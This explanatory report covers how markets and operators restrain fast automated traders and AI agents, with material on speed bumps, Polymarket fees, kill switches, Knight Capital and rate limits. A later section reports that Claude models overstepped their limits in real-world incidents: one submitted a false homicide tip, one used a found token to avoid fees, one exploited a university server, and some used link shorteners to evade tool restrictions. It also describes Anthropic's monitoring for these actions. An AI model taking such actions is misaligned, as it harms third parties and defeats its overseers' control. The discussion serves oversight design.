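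The students were still racing one another, so spending did not collapse. The delay made it less likely that anyone would win the prize, but if the computer was slow to withdraw its offer, the fastest student still won the whole prize. The students may also have responded to the delay less than the payoffs warranted. In a group with the middle technology, a student whose two rivals spent everything would gain about 21 coins on average by doing the same. A five-second asymmetric delay shrinks that gain to about 8 coins, less than the 10 or 20 coins that spending everything costs.

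The result doesn't transfer directly to real exchanges. The experiment's delays were about as long as the reaction times, whereas a one-millisecond delay is around a hundred times longer than a typical race. Real asymmetric delays should therefore protect market makers much better. But trading firms also use their equipment on exchanges without speed bumps, so one exchange's delay may hardly change what they spend.

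### Conflicting results from TSX Alpha

Economists disagree about how TSX Alpha's random delay, an asymmetric speed bump used in a real market, affected liquidity. According to Khapko and Zoican's summary of the research, Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017) found that liquidity worsened across the Canadian market, while Anderson and colleagues (2018) found no market-wide effect. Anderson and colleagues did find that TSX Alpha's frequent users got more of their orders filled and traded in larger amounts than occasional users.

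TSX Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate in either study. The negative result still has a plausible explanation. A market maker could watch trades on other Canadian exchanges and withdraw its offers on TSX Alpha while incoming orders waited. An investor buying on several exchanges at once would then find less for sale than the screens had shown. Spreads based on posted prices might not reflect this harm, because an offer that disappears when someone tries to accept it still counts as posted.

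Some evidence favours the symmetric design. Khapko and Zoican cite a 2019 study by Hu, which found narrower spreads and less risk of trading against better-informed traders after IEX became a full stock exchange.

### US order-protection rules

Offers that disappear are a bigger problem if brokers have to try to trade against them. Under the US order protection rule, Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, an exchange generally may not execute a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, so in practice brokers must often send orders to whichever exchange displays the best price.

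The rule protects only prices that traders can reach immediately. When the SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in 2016, it decided that a price could still count as immediately available if the delay was too short to matter, and its staff set the limit at one millisecond. IEX's delay is below that limit, but TSX Alpha's would not be.

According to Baldauf and Mollner, none of the 13 US stock exchanges had an asymmetric delay in 2019, although Cboe's EDGA exchange had applied for one. The SEC rejected the application in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination.

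In 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the order protection rule. Without it, brokers would still have to seek the best execution for their customers, but they could avoid an exchange whose offers tend to vanish. An exchange that wanted a longer delay would no longer risk losing protection for its prices. But the SEC would still have to approve the delay, so the objection that stopped EDGA would still apply.

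### Matching orders in batches

A speed bump keeps continuous trading and gives one side a head start. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and match them at the single price where supply meets demand.

Under this system, a small speed advantage almost never matters. If a rival is 100 microseconds faster than the market maker, the difference matters only when news breaks so late in the interval that the rival's order arrives before the auction and the market maker's cancellation does not. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that happens about one time in a thousand.

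Even then, the rivals have to compete on price, because arriving first doesn't help. If several of them want shares offered at 100.02 that are now worth 100.10, they bid the auction price up to about 100.10, and the market maker sells at a fair price.

Batch auctions make everyone wait, for half the interval on average. A person would not notice 50 milliseconds, but a firm that wants to sell shares it has just bought bears the risk that their price falls while it waits. Traders also don't learn their price until the auction ends, while prices on continuous exchanges keep moving. An exchange that switched to batch auctions on its own might lose customers who want an immediate and certain price.

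A larger obstacle may be the effort of switching to batch auctions, which Khapko and Zoican say would require a thorough overhaul of exchanges' infrastructure and trading systems. Baldauf and Mollner prefer asymmetric delays partly because exchanges and traders are more likely to accept such a small change. Khapko and Zoican also cite one laboratory study, by Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in which batch auctions gave better liquidity than continuous trading.

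### Polymarket's taker fees

Polymarket, a prediction market, has used both fees and delays against fast takers. A share on Polymarket pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents even odds. Some of its busiest markets ask whether bitcoin will be higher or lower at the end of the next 5 or 15 minutes. A program that follows bitcoin's price elsewhere can spot offers on Polymarket that do not yet reflect the latest change.

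Polymarket originally charged nothing for trades in its 15-minute crypto markets. On January 5, 2026, it began charging takers in those markets (Polymarket, 2026). Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* that the change aimed to neutralise latency arbitrage.

Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* gives the original fee terms. A taker who bought 100 shares at 50 cents paid a fee of $0.78, or 1.56% of the $50 trade, which was the peak rate. At 10 cents a share, the rate was only 0.2%. Concentrating the fee on even odds makes sense because a small move in bitcoin changes the likely outcome most when the result is close. With the fee, an arbitrageur could profit at even odds only if an offer was mispriced by more than 0.78 cents a share.

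The fee also paid for rebates to market makers. Polymarket promised makers all of the fee revenue for January 9 to 11 and 20% of it for the following week. Such rebates compensate makers for some of their losses to faster traders and encourage them to post more offers.

Polymarket then extended the fees and changed its delays several times. Most of the dates below come from its own changelogs.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
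|---|---|
| February 12 | Five-minute crypto markets open with the same fees |
| February 18 | Fees begin in college basketball and Italian Serie A football |
| March 6 | Fees begin in all newly created crypto markets |
| March 30 | Fees begin in most other categories, but not geopolitics |
| June 5 | Takers lose the right to cancel during the 250-millisecond delay |
| August 17 | The delay in crypto markets falls to 50 milliseconds |
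| September 4 | The delay in crypto markets rises to 150 milliseconds |
| November 20 | New fee rates take effect, with rebates that depend on trading volume |

The formula Polymarket now uses is:

fee = *C* × *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

*C* is the number of shares, *p* is the price in dollars and *r* is a rate that depends on the type of market. For the 5- and 15-minute bitcoin markets *r* is 0.05, so the fee for buying 100 shares at 50 cents is 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $1.25, or 2.5% of the $50 trade. For other crypto markets *r* is 0.01 and the fee on the same trade is $0.25. Until November 20, *r* was 0.07 in all crypto markets and the fee was $1.75. Even after that cut, the fee on the 5- and 15-minute bitcoin markets is well above January's peak.

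Under the November terms, Polymarket returns between 10% and 60% of the fee to takers in the upper tiers of a rebate programme, with an adjustment for price. If a top-tier taker got 60% back, the $1.25 fee would fall to $0.50, and an offer would need to be wrong by only half a cent a share to be worth accepting. The rebate makes the fee less of a deterrent to the most active takers, who are likely to include the fastest bots.

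The rebates for makers now favour large firms as well. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* sets a minimum of $200,000 in weighted trading volume over 30 days. Makers that reach it get between 3% and 15% of the fees their own trades generate. Before November, makers of any size shared 20% of the fees in each crypto market.

### Did the fee deter bots?

Bots remained common after the fee began. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) examined the accounts that accepted offers between February 15 and March 15. Automated accounts made up 62% of volume in 15-minute markets and 55% in five-minute markets, compared with 45% in hourly markets and 31% in longer ones. In the five-minute markets, 6,189 bot accounts made 56 million trades, while 43,898 casual accounts made 166,000.

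There are no comparable figures from before January, so the bots' share could have been higher without the fee. Armani identified bots by how often and how regularly they traded, which doesn't show whether they were exploiting stale offers.

Polymarket's revenue also suggests that its fee does more than deter arbitrageurs. The fee applies to every taker, including casual ones, and has become a large source of income. Polymarket collected $23.7 million in the 83 days to March 30 and passed on 20 to 25% of it to makers. A fee that only drove arbitrageurs away would raise almost nothing from them, much as Oslo's fee apparently raised nothing from high-frequency traders. Armani argues that the rebates narrow spreads and so attract more trading, but gives no data on spreads.

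Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, estimate the effect of fees on spreads. They assembled records of 1.2 billion trades and used the fact that different categories started charging fees in different months. According to their main estimates, spreads widened by 0.8 cents on a share that pays $1. The proportion of wash trading, in which traders deal with themselves to inflate volume, fell by 0.036 percentage points. They suggest that casual traders left, so makers widened their spreads because they faced better-informed takers.

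However, these estimates exclude the up-or-down markets, where bots were most active and which the fee first targeted. For those markets, Qin and Yang mention a rise in a measure of one-sided trading, which they interpret as a sign of informed takers. But that measure and one of their measures of illiquidity fail the pre-trend check, meaning that they were already drifting before the fees began. The spread and wash-trading measures were stable beforehand, which makes them more credible.

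Qin and Yang also call some of their own statistical results implausibly strong and advise reading them as a guide to direction and rough size. The estimated widening of 0.8 cents is as large as the median spread in 2026, yet that median had risen by only about 0.1 cents since 2025.

The study may also have misdated the crypto fees. Its schedule has them starting in January, but until March 6 they applied only to the short up-or-down markets that the main estimates leave out. If the study used the January date for all crypto markets, it counted many as charging fees when trading in them was still free. It therefore doesn't establish whether Polymarket's fee reduced latency arbitrage.

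### Polymarket's delays

For a time Polymarket also held takers' orders for 500 milliseconds, which gave makers time to update their prices. One trader quoted in BitcoinEthereumNews' *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants* called the arrangement "basically free money". Polymarket removed the delay without an announcement, apparently after the five-minute markets opened in February. By early June it had a 250-millisecond delay on up-or-down markets in crypto and finance.

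At first, takers could cancel orders during the delay. A program could send an order, watch the bitcoin price for a quarter of a second and cancel if it moved the wrong way. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that takers have been unable to do this since June 5. According to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*, the system holds an order that would trade immediately and refuses requests to cancel it. When the delay ends, the system repeats its checks and either matches the order or adds it to the book.

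The cut to 50 milliseconds in August lasted only 18 days. Polymarket gives no reason for going back up to 150, but it may have found that makers needed more time than it expected.

A delay protects makers only if their cancellations take effect before it ends. EconoTimes' *Polymarket's Nex Logs 3.76-Millisecond P99 Order Latency in Tests* (2026) reports that on Polymarket's existing system the slowest 1% of cancellations took at least 628 milliseconds, more than four times the current delay. In tests of a replacement, which might launch in mid-December, the figure was 3.2 milliseconds. On a faster system, a much shorter delay could give makers the same protection.

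In August Polymarket also changed how it settles up-or-down markets. It had used a single price at the end of the period, so a move in the last second could decide the result. Five-minute markets now settle on the average price over 60 seconds, and a jump in the final second moves that average by only about a sixtieth of the jump. This makes late information less valuable, so traders have less reason to compete on speed.

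Other trading platforms have chosen different exemptions. According to its *Maker Protection*, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken delays taker orders in some of its derivatives markets but exempts the ten most liquid to avoid slowing active takers there. Crypto.com delays customers' bets on sports by three seconds but exempts its market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). Baldauf and Mollner defend asymmetric delays on the ground that they depend on the type of order and not on who sends it, a standard that Crypto.com's rule doesn't meet.

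### Tickets and other scarce goods

The same kind of race occurs outside finance whenever something scarce, such as a concert ticket, a restaurant table or an appointment, goes to whoever makes the first valid request. An AI agent that submits its request as soon as a sale opens will beat most people. Delaying every request equally would not help, because the agent would still be first. There is also no market maker to protect, so the seller has to make the order of arrival matter less.

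A ticket seller can use an online waiting room to give everyone who arrives before the sale opens a random place in the queue. A lottery goes further by accepting entries for a day or a week and drawing the winners afterwards. Both treat a group of requests as simultaneous, as a batch auction does, but they allocate tickets by chance instead of price. Lottery entrants don't know whether to make other plans until the draw. And since the draw ignores how much people want the tickets, some winners will be tempted to resell them.

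Random selection also rewards people who enter many times. Suppose 9,000 fans enter a draw for 1,000 tickets, one ticket per entry, and a reseller enters with 1,000 fake accounts. The reseller can expect to win 100 tickets without being fast. AI agents could make this easier by creating and managing the accounts. The seller therefore needs to know which entries belong to the same person. This matters much less when tickets go to the fastest buyers.

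The US lottery for H-1B work visas had this problem. Several employers could each enter the same worker, which improved that worker's chances. According to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible entries for the 2024 fiscal year were for people with more than one entry. The agency then began drawing people instead of entries, using passports or travel documents to identify them. The next year, entries for people with more than one fell to 47,314.

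### Why delays do little against bulk crawling

A crawler copying a website needs many pages but usually isn't racing anyone to get them, so it matters little whether a particular page arrives a second later. The number of pages it can fetch per second is roughly the number of requests it has open divided by the time each one takes. If the site adds a one-second delay, a crawler with 1,000 requests open can still fetch nearly 1,000 pages a second, and it can make up any loss by opening more. The site has to keep all those connections open, which uses some of its memory.

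Any number of orders could wait out Polymarket's half-second delay at the same time. BitcoinEthereumNews was therefore wrong to say that the delay had limited each five-minute market to 600 taker trades. That limit would have applied only if each order had to wait for the previous one to finish.

If an AI agent has to read each response before choosing its next request, a two-second delay per request adds almost 17 minutes to a task of 500 requests. A crawler copying a whole site can send many requests at once, so delays alone would slow it much less than an agent doing careful work for one person. To slow the crawler, the site would also have to limit how many requests each user can have open at once.

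## Kill switches and automatic trading halts

Fees and delays leave a faulty program running, so someone has to stop it if its orders are doing damage every second. A kill switch immediately stops one participant by cancelling its open orders or revoking its access. A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices cross a set limit.

Stock markets use kill switches and automatic trading halts, along with automatic checks on each order. In the table, "position" means the shares a firm holds, or owes because it sold shares it didn't own.

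| Control | Trigger | Who operates it | Open orders | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order breaks a limit on price, size or total exposure | The broker, automatically | Stay open, but the new order is rejected | Unchanged |
| Firm's kill switch | A person's decision or an automatic alarm | The trading firm | Cancelled on any or all exchanges | Unchanged |
| Exchange's kill switch | The firm's request, duplicate orders or a suspension | The exchange | Cancelled on that exchange | Unchanged |
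| Cancellation on disconnection | The firm's connection drops | The exchange, automatically | Mostly cancelled | Unchanged |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A large fall in a share index | All exchanges, automatically | Depends on each exchange's rules | Unchanged, and nobody can sell until trading resumes |

None of these controls undoes a trade. A firm that has bought a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake still owns them after it uses its kill switch. Exchanges can cancel some obviously mistaken trades under separate rules, but generally only if the price was far from normal.

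### From the broker's checks to a lost connection

In the United States, the broker that connects a trader to the exchange makes the first check. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the rule requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

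A capital limit works properly only if it counts orders that have not traded yet. Suppose a firm has a limit of $50 million, positions worth $40 million and open orders worth $8 million. A new $3 million order could take the total to $51 million, so the broker should reject it. If the broker counted only the positions and the new order, it would get a total of $43 million and accept the order.

A kill switch cancels orders that have already reached the market but have not yet been filled. The European Union's technical standard RTS 6, formally Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately, on every venue they use. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, which lets them stop one program and leave the others running. Compliance staff must have constant access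 to the kill switch or to someone who can operate it.

RTS 6 also requires that, after an algorithm has carried out its strategy a set number of times, the system automatically disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

If the firm can't cancel its own orders, it can ask the exchange to do so. A companion standard, RTS 7, requires trading venues to be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders. They can cancel orders at the member's request, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or its regulator has suspended the member. But an exchange can cancel only the orders in its own book, so a firm that had lost control of its orders on ten exchanges would need all ten to act.

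Many exchanges also cancel a firm's orders if its connection drops. The firm's computer and the exchange's computer send each other short signals at regular intervals, and if the firm's signals stop for too long, the exchange assumes that the firm can no longer manage its orders. Cancelling them protects a market maker from trading at prices it can't update, but it can also remove an order meant to reduce a risky position. Some exchanges leave longer-term orders in place.

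### The Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the resulting positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

The program, called SMARS, took in customers' orders, split each into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

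| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From July 27 | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The system has sent 97 of these emails, and nobody has acted on them. The eighth server starts sending orders without counting what it has already traded. |
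| Just after the open | Senior staff notice large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems can't match to a customer's order. They can't quickly tell where the positions are coming from. |
| Before about 10:15 a.m. | Technicians look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activates Power Peg on those as well. |
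| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

A pre-trade check was the control most likely to have prevented this. Knight had a price check, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. As the SEC points out, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check could have caught the fault within seconds, since each customer order was generating about 19,000 trades on average.

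A capital limit for the whole firm would have been slower but still useful. The account that held the positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to SMARS. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, even a $500 million limit would have stopped SMARS after about three and a half minutes, and Knight would have lost about $35 million if losses grew in proportion.

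A kill switch could also have limited the damage, provided it blocked new orders as well as cancelling old ones. But someone would have had to decide to use it, and Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its monitoring tool sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so a five-minute discussion would have cost about $50 million.

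The other controls would have done little. Knight's connections were working, so no exchange had reason to cancel its orders automatically. Each exchange saw only some of the orders, from a firm that normally traded heavily. The market as a whole barely moved, partly because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so a market-wide circuit breaker would not have stopped Knight.

An order-to-trade fee would not have caught the problem either. Under Oslo's terms, Knight's 4 million trades would have entitled it to about 280 million free orders. Knight was also already losing far more money than any exchange would charge. Those losses fell on the firm that controlled the program, as a corrective charge should, but SMARS had no way to take them into account.

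The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Selling ahead of a circuit breaker

US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The pause gives people time to check the news, find money and correct faulty programs.

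However, a halt that traders can see coming may encourage them to sell. An investor who plans to sell later in the day may do so immediately if a halt looks likely. Each early sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives others the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a formal model of it in 1994.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On January 4, the rule's first day, the index was down 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 this took about two minutes, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

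Something similar happened in the US market on October 27, 1997. The rules at the time halted trading for 30 minutes when the Dow Jones index fell 350 points and for an hour when it fell 550 points, or about 4.5% and 7% that day. After the first halt, the index fell to the second limit in less than half an hour, and the market closed early.

These episodes are suggestive, but they can't show how fast prices would have fallen without the rule, since traders already had reasons to sell. But US share trading halted on four days in March 2020 after falls of 7%, and an industry working group that reviewed those days found no significant magnet effect. The spacing of the limits may matter, because a further fall of only two percentage points after the first halt would close China's market for the day, while closing the US market in 2020 would have taken a further fall of 13 points.

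Similar behaviour is possible on other shared systems. If a website announced that it would suspend all automated access whenever its load reached 90% of capacity, deployers would have a reason to send their requests earlier as the load rose. A less predictable limit would weaken that incentive but make it harder for honest users to plan.

### Proposals for AI in markets

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, is considering whether trading by AI agents calls for new controls of this kind. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She is concerned that agents might respond to the same trigger in similar ways and so worsen a market fall.

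The Bank, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents could cause herding. According to Breeden, this work "can also explore" whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank has not adopted any such guardrail, and in the speech Breeden did not propose what would trigger one or say who would operate it.

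Such a guardrail might fill a gap in existing controls. If fifty firms used the same faulty model, a kill switch at one firm would stop only a small part of the selling, while a circuit breaker would also stop everyone whose programs were working properly. A more precise control would stop only the orders that depended on that model, but exchanges would need to know which model was behind each order. RTS 6 makes each firm keep track of its own algorithms, but this doesn't show when two firms' algorithms rely on the same model.

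According to the consultancy Gartner, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would require major AI developers to be able to shut down their models and would give the federal government emergency powers to slow or stop them. A shutdown would affect every business using the model, including those whose agents had caused no problems. Gartner advises companies to design their systems to keep operating if a supplier's model goes offline.

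### Ways to stop an AI agent

Operators and deployers already have several ways to stop an AI agent. Each cuts off something the agent needs, such as money, permission or a connection, but some of its work may continue.

| Control | Who can use it | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The deployer or a paid service | New paid requests | Free requests and jobs already under way |
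| Revoked credentials | Whoever issued them | New access to that service | Work on the agent's own computer and on other services |
| Suspended account | The service's operator | The account's activity on that service | The same agent under another account |
| Withdrawn network access | The deployer or hosting company | New contact with outside systems | Local programs and jobs already sent elsewhere |

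Callahan warns in the blog post *kill switches for autonomous ai agents* that cutting off the AI model doesn't necessarily stop scripts the agent has already started. Ending the agent's main process may likewise leave a failed request in a queue to be retried. A thorough stop therefore has to cover several parts of the system and prevent an automatic restart. It should also preserve records of what the agent was doing.

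A spending cap resembles a broker's capital limit, and it can fail in the same way if costs are counted too late. The overspend is roughly the number of agents times what each spends per minute times the billing delay in minutes. If 50 agents each spend $2 a minute and billing is ten minutes behind, they can exceed the cap by $1,000. A provider can avoid this by setting aside the maximum cost of each request before it starts and refunding whatever is left over.

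Credentials that expire quickly can work much like cancellation on disconnection. If an agent's permission lasts ten minutes and a supervising program has to renew it, the agent loses access within ten minutes of the supervisor failing, even if the deployer doesn't notice the failure or send a command. But before each renewal, the supervisor must check more than whether the agent is connected and running normally, because an agent that is doing damage may still pass those checks, as SMARS would have.

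### Unfinished tasks and several providers

Stopping a program halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. A trading firm might buy shares and plan to sell a related contract a moment later to protect itself against a fall in price. If a kill switch stops the program between the two trades, the firm is left holding the shares without that protection. Similarly, an AI agent moving customer records to a new database could be stopped after it has deleted the old copies but before it has finished checking the new ones.

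Many databases let software designers reduce this danger by grouping related changes into a single transaction, so that a stop before the end cancels them all. This is harder when an agent deals with separate companies. If it is stopped after buying a flight but before booking the hotel, no shared database can reverse the purchase. The deployer needs a plan for a stop at each stage, such as having the agent reserve both before paying for either, or buy a refundable ticket. An emergency stop could also let an agent complete a short list of safe closing steps, but a malfunctioning agent can't be trusted to choose those steps.

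Work spread across several companies is also harder to stop. An agent might use an AI model from one company, run on a second company's computers, store code with a third and make payments through a fourth. Each company can end its own service but may know nothing about the others. If the company supplying the model cut the agent off, a payment the agent had already scheduled could still go through.

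The deployer is in the best position to stop everything an AI agent is doing, if it keeps a list of the agent's accounts, credentials and running jobs. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to be able to trace every order to an algorithm and cancel it on any venue. A deployer could give each agent its own credentials, so that it could shut down one without interrupting the others and see from its records which agent had sent each request.

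### A false police tip

All these controls depend on a person or program noticing a reason to use them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites. Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact", but some took a long time to discover.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden it to sign in or register on a site, give personal details, buy anything or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Although it had seen no one and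 the page contained no description of a person, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police said they had been unaware of the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, where the spam filter had flagged it and kept it from being forwarded to them. The filter did not alert anyone at Anthropic.

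The useful control would have been a check before submission, similar to a broker's pre-trade check. It could have let the model read pages and fill in forms, but held each form until a person or another program approved it. A faster kill switch would not have helped, because the harmful action took a single request and the test could then carry on normally, and neither would a spending cap, because submitting the form was free.

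Other cases in the report show why revoking an agent's own credentials may not be enough. During a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in a public dashboard run by a state agency. Bot Mutiny reports that the model used the token to search the agency's database "without paying the fee". The token belonged to the dashboard, so cancelling it could have cut off the public until the agency replaced it. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool hosted by a university. It ran commands on the university's server by exploiting a flaw in the server's software, so it didn't need a credential.

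Anthropic also found models using link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. It says most of the behaviour it found is a form of persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Blocking one route may therefore lead an agent to look for another, so the deployer should treat the first blocked attempt as a possible reason to end the task.

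Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop the company has built, which monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Those triggers would not obviously have caught the police tip, because the model was allowed to visit real websites and filled in a form on one.

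According to Bot Mutiny, the company also says it has tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. That is a useful minimum, but the designers already knew what those cases looked like, so the tools may do less well against new ones. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. Like a circuit breaker, this also stops agents that were behaving properly, but it doesn't depend on identifying the bad ones first.

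### False alarms

A more sensitive detector catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more useful work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the numbers. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August.

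Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the first scan had been an automatic kill switch, it would have ended about 2.3 million tasks for each serious incident it caught. Anthropic deliberately made the scan broad and never meant it to stop anything, but the results show how much checking may be needed before a warning leads to a stop.

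How certain an operator needs to be depends on the costs of both mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful action through and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a false alarm costs $5 in repeated work and a harmful action would cost $5,000, the operator should stop the action whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1%. At one serious incident per 2.3 million flags, $5 false alarms would be worth accepting only if each incident cost more than about $11.5 million.

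An operator can reduce *C* by stopping a smaller part of the work. Holding one form for approval disrupts much less than ending the whole task, and ending one task disrupts less than suspending every agent the deployer runs. The operator could therefore hold a single action on weak evidence and save a full shutdown for when the evidence is strong or the possible damage is very large. This works only if someone reviews the held actions promptly. Knight's staff received 97 emails before the market opened, but the company had never set those messages up as alerts.

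## Rate limits, congestion prices and computational puzzles

An operator can protect a shared system from overload without deciding which programs are faulty. It can cap each user's requests, raise the price of a request when the system is busy, or make the user's computer solve a computational puzzle before answering the request. A cap requires a way to tell users apart, and a price also requires a way to bill them. A puzzle requires neither, which makes it attractive to websites that can't identify their crawlers.

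### How a token bucket works

Many rate limits use an algorithm called a token bucket. Each user has an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate, and each request uses some of them up. Let *b* be the most tokens the bucket can hold, *r* the number added per second, *T* the number left after the previous request and *t* the seconds since then. When a request that costs *c* tokens arrives, the system does the following:

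1. It refills the bucket by setting *T* to the smaller of *b* and *T* + *r* × *t*.
2. If *T* is at least *c*, it accepts the request and subtracts *c* from *T*.
3. Otherwise it refuses the request and subtracts nothing.

Over any period of *t* seconds, a user can spend at most *b* + *r* × *t* tokens. The refill rate *r* therefore limits the long-run average, and the bucket size *b* limits the size of a burst.

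Polymarket's *CLOB Trading Rate Limits* sets out a scheme of this kind for the prediction market's order book. A standard account gets 40 order tokens a second and can store 60. If its program sends 100 orders a second, a full bucket empties in one second, and after that only 40 orders a second get through. An account with more than $10 million of trading in 30 days gets 600 tokens a second and can store 900. The cap rises with the amount a user trades, like the free allowance in an order-to-trade fee.

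Cancellations have their own bucket, twice as large, so a market maker that has used up its tokens on new orders can still withdraw stale ones. A request to cancel everything needs only one token to start, and Polymarket deducts the rest once it knows how many orders it has cancelled. A standard account with a full bucket of 120 tokens could cancel 500 orders at once, but its balance would fall to 381 tokens below zero. At 80 tokens a second, it would wait almost five seconds before it could cancel anything else.

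Polymarket planned to accept excess requests but mark them with a warning for two weeks from July 24, 2026. Its *Predictions Changelog*, which runs to November 16, does not record when enforcement of the scheme began.

### Allowances over a fixed period

Another common design allows a set number of requests in any period of a given length. According to Polymarket's *Changelog*, each network address can send up to 5,000 single orders in ten seconds but only 120,000 in ten minutes. A program that sends orders at the ten-second limit, 500 a second, reaches the ten-minute limit in 120,000 ÷ 500 = 240 seconds.

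The ten-minute window slides continuously, so each order stops counting ten minutes after the program sent it. The program used its whole allowance in four minutes and has none for the next six. Polymarket's *Rate Limits* says that the system delays or queues excess requests rather than immediately rejecting them.

A token bucket holding 120,000 tokens and refilling at 200 a second would have the same ten-minute average. Because it refills while the program is sending, a program sending 500 orders a second would take 120,000 ÷ (500 − 200) = 400 seconds to empty it, and could then continue at 200 orders a second. A market maker is much safer changing its prices more slowly than being unable to change them for six minutes.

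Polymarket raised its limit on orders per ten minutes from 3,000 in May 2025 to 48,000 in April 2026 and 120,000 in June, a fortyfold increase in just over a year. Rate caps, like the thresholds for order-to-trade fees, need revising as capacity and normal use change.

The effect of a rate limit also depends on what it counts. Companies that sell access to AI models commonly limit the amount of text a user can process per minute as well as the number of requests, because one request may contain a sentence and another a whole codebase. A limit on text therefore tracks the provider's costs more closely than a limit on requests. Suppose a deployer can send two million words a minute, and its agents resend 100,000 words of earlier work with every step. Its agents can then take only 20 steps a minute between them, even if the limit on requests would permit hundreds.

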